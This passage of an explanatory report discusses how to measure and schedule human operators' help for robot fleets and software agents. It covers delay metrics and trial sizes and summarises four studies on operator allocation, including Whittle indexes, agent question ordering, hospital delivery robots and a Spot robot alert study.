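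The company should measure delay from the moment the trouble began, as reviewers judge it from the recordings. Suppose operators take an average of 2 minutes to help the 30 robots with alerts and 25 minutes to help the 10 missed robots. The average delay is almost 8 minutes. Measuring from the alert instead would exclude the 10 missed robots, because they had no alert, and give an average of 2 minutes or less.

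The length of the trial also depends on the outcome chosen. If the average delay varies from shift to shift with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, the company needs about 126 shifts for an 80% chance of detecting a one-minute improvement. At three shifts a day, that takes six weeks. Detecting a change in serious harm takes much longer because serious harm is rare. If a robot blocks an emergency vehicle in one shift out of 100, detecting a drop to one in 200 would take more than 9,000 shifts, or eight and a half years at one site.

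A single company probably can't show that the tool prevents such incidents, but it can measure something closely connected to them, such as the total minutes robots spend blocking roads and entrances, and report every serious incident. It should also count harms the tool might cause, including wrong advice from hurried operators and longer waits for robots with low scores.

### What recent robot studies tested

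For years, researchers have studied how to divide operators among robots, mostly in simulation. In *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021) simulated up to 25 robots traveling through a series of waypoints. At each step a robot could advance, stay where it was or get stuck, and a stuck robot stayed stuck until an operator helped. Operators could also help a robot before it got stuck.

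The method gives each robot a number called a Whittle index. If the company had to pay for each minute of an operator's time, the index would be the price per minute at which helping the robot now and leaving it alone would cost the same. Operators go to the robots with the highest indexes.

In small problems, with up to four robots and two operators, the method's results were within 13% of the best possible. In larger problems it beat all the alternatives, and sending operators to randomly chosen stuck robots did worst. With nine robots and three operators, the method chose which robots to help in about two millionths of a second, while a method that looked two steps ahead took a minute.

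The simulation made the method's task much easier, however, because the method used each robot's exact chance of failure and the robots failed independently. A real company would have to estimate those chances, and in a power cut or network failure the robots wouldn't fail independently.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, found that the best order for two tasks can depend on what else is waiting, which a method that scores each task separately can't take into account. They modeled software agents, not robots, that share one human and can look for missing information while they wait. In one example, task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer alone. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has a 10% chance. If only these two are waiting, the human should answer A first. If a third task that only the human can resolve is also waiting, the human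 should answer B first, because A's agent may well find its own answer, leaving the human free for the third task.

Neither task changed, so no score based only on A and B could give both answers. Many of Waymo's cars also resolve their own requests while waiting, so the same problem could arise in its fleet. The practical loss may be small. In this example, choosing the wrong task first raised the total cost by less than 1% with two tasks and by about 4% with three.

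Wang and colleagues propose a method that estimates how much each task in a pair delays the other. Across 864 invented cases with three or four tasks, the method came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average, and its costs were 18% to 31% below those of three common rules. But the model assumes that the human's answers are always correct, and the school bus case in Austin shows that this assumption is not safe for robots.

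In *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, Siwek and Świetlicka (2026) replayed 33,079 real transport requests from a German university hospital in a simulation with two delivery robots, which needed staff to load, unload and clean them. Software assigned each delivery to either a robot or a human porter. Forecasting how much staff time the robots would need reduced lateness by 13% compared with ignoring that time.

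The researchers then tested whether the forecast chose better robot deliveries or merely fewer of them. Most of its benefit disappeared when they compared it with a rule that chose the same number at random. It still chose better than the forecast that ignored staff time when both chose the same number of robot deliveries. A company with a robot fleet could use the same control to check whether a stricter tool shortens the queue more than dropping the same number of alerts at random would.

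Siwek and Świetlicka also measured the burden on staff. Under the forecasting rule, 46% of robot deliveries began when no porter was free, compared with 18% under the random rule. Using robots only when staff were available halved the number of calls and reduced lateness further, mostly because the software sent fewer robots. Using no robots still gave the lowest average lateness. The hospital's records didn't include urgency, so the researchers assigned it at random, but halving the share of urgent requests didn't change the main comparison.

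Only Jiang and colleagues tested their method with people and a physical robot. Twenty participants each supervised a four-legged Spot robot in three ten-minute sessions, held in random order: one without alerts, one with the simple rule based on lack of progress, and one with the learned method. Participants also had to check objects that the robot had detected, so they couldn't watch it constantly.

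| | No alerts | Simple rule | Learned method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Share of alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 52 | 44 | 39 |

The learned method did better on every measure in the table. Recovery after an alert was about three seconds faster, but this could be due to chance, and participants didn't trust the robot more. Multiplying the averages gives roughly seven successful alerts per session with the learned method and eight with the simple rule, so the improvement came from fewer unsuccessful alerts. The study doesn't report how often the robot needed help but didn't ask for it.

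None of the four studies passes the whole sequence of tests:

| | Where tested | Several robots or tasks competing for help | Simple rule for comparison | Random assignment with real operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dahiya and colleagues | Simulation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Simulation and software agents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Siwek and Świetlicka | Simulation with hospital records | Yes | Yes | No |
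| Jiang and colleagues | Simulation and one physical robot | No | Yes | Yes |

Jiang and colleagues come closest, but they used only one robot, so there was nothing to rank, and they leave competition between robots for future work. Their alert rate also suits a difficult ten-minute mission better than a large fleet. If 500 robots each sent 10.7 alerts every ten minutes, operators would receive 535 alerts a minute, about 500 times as many as in the invented fleet.
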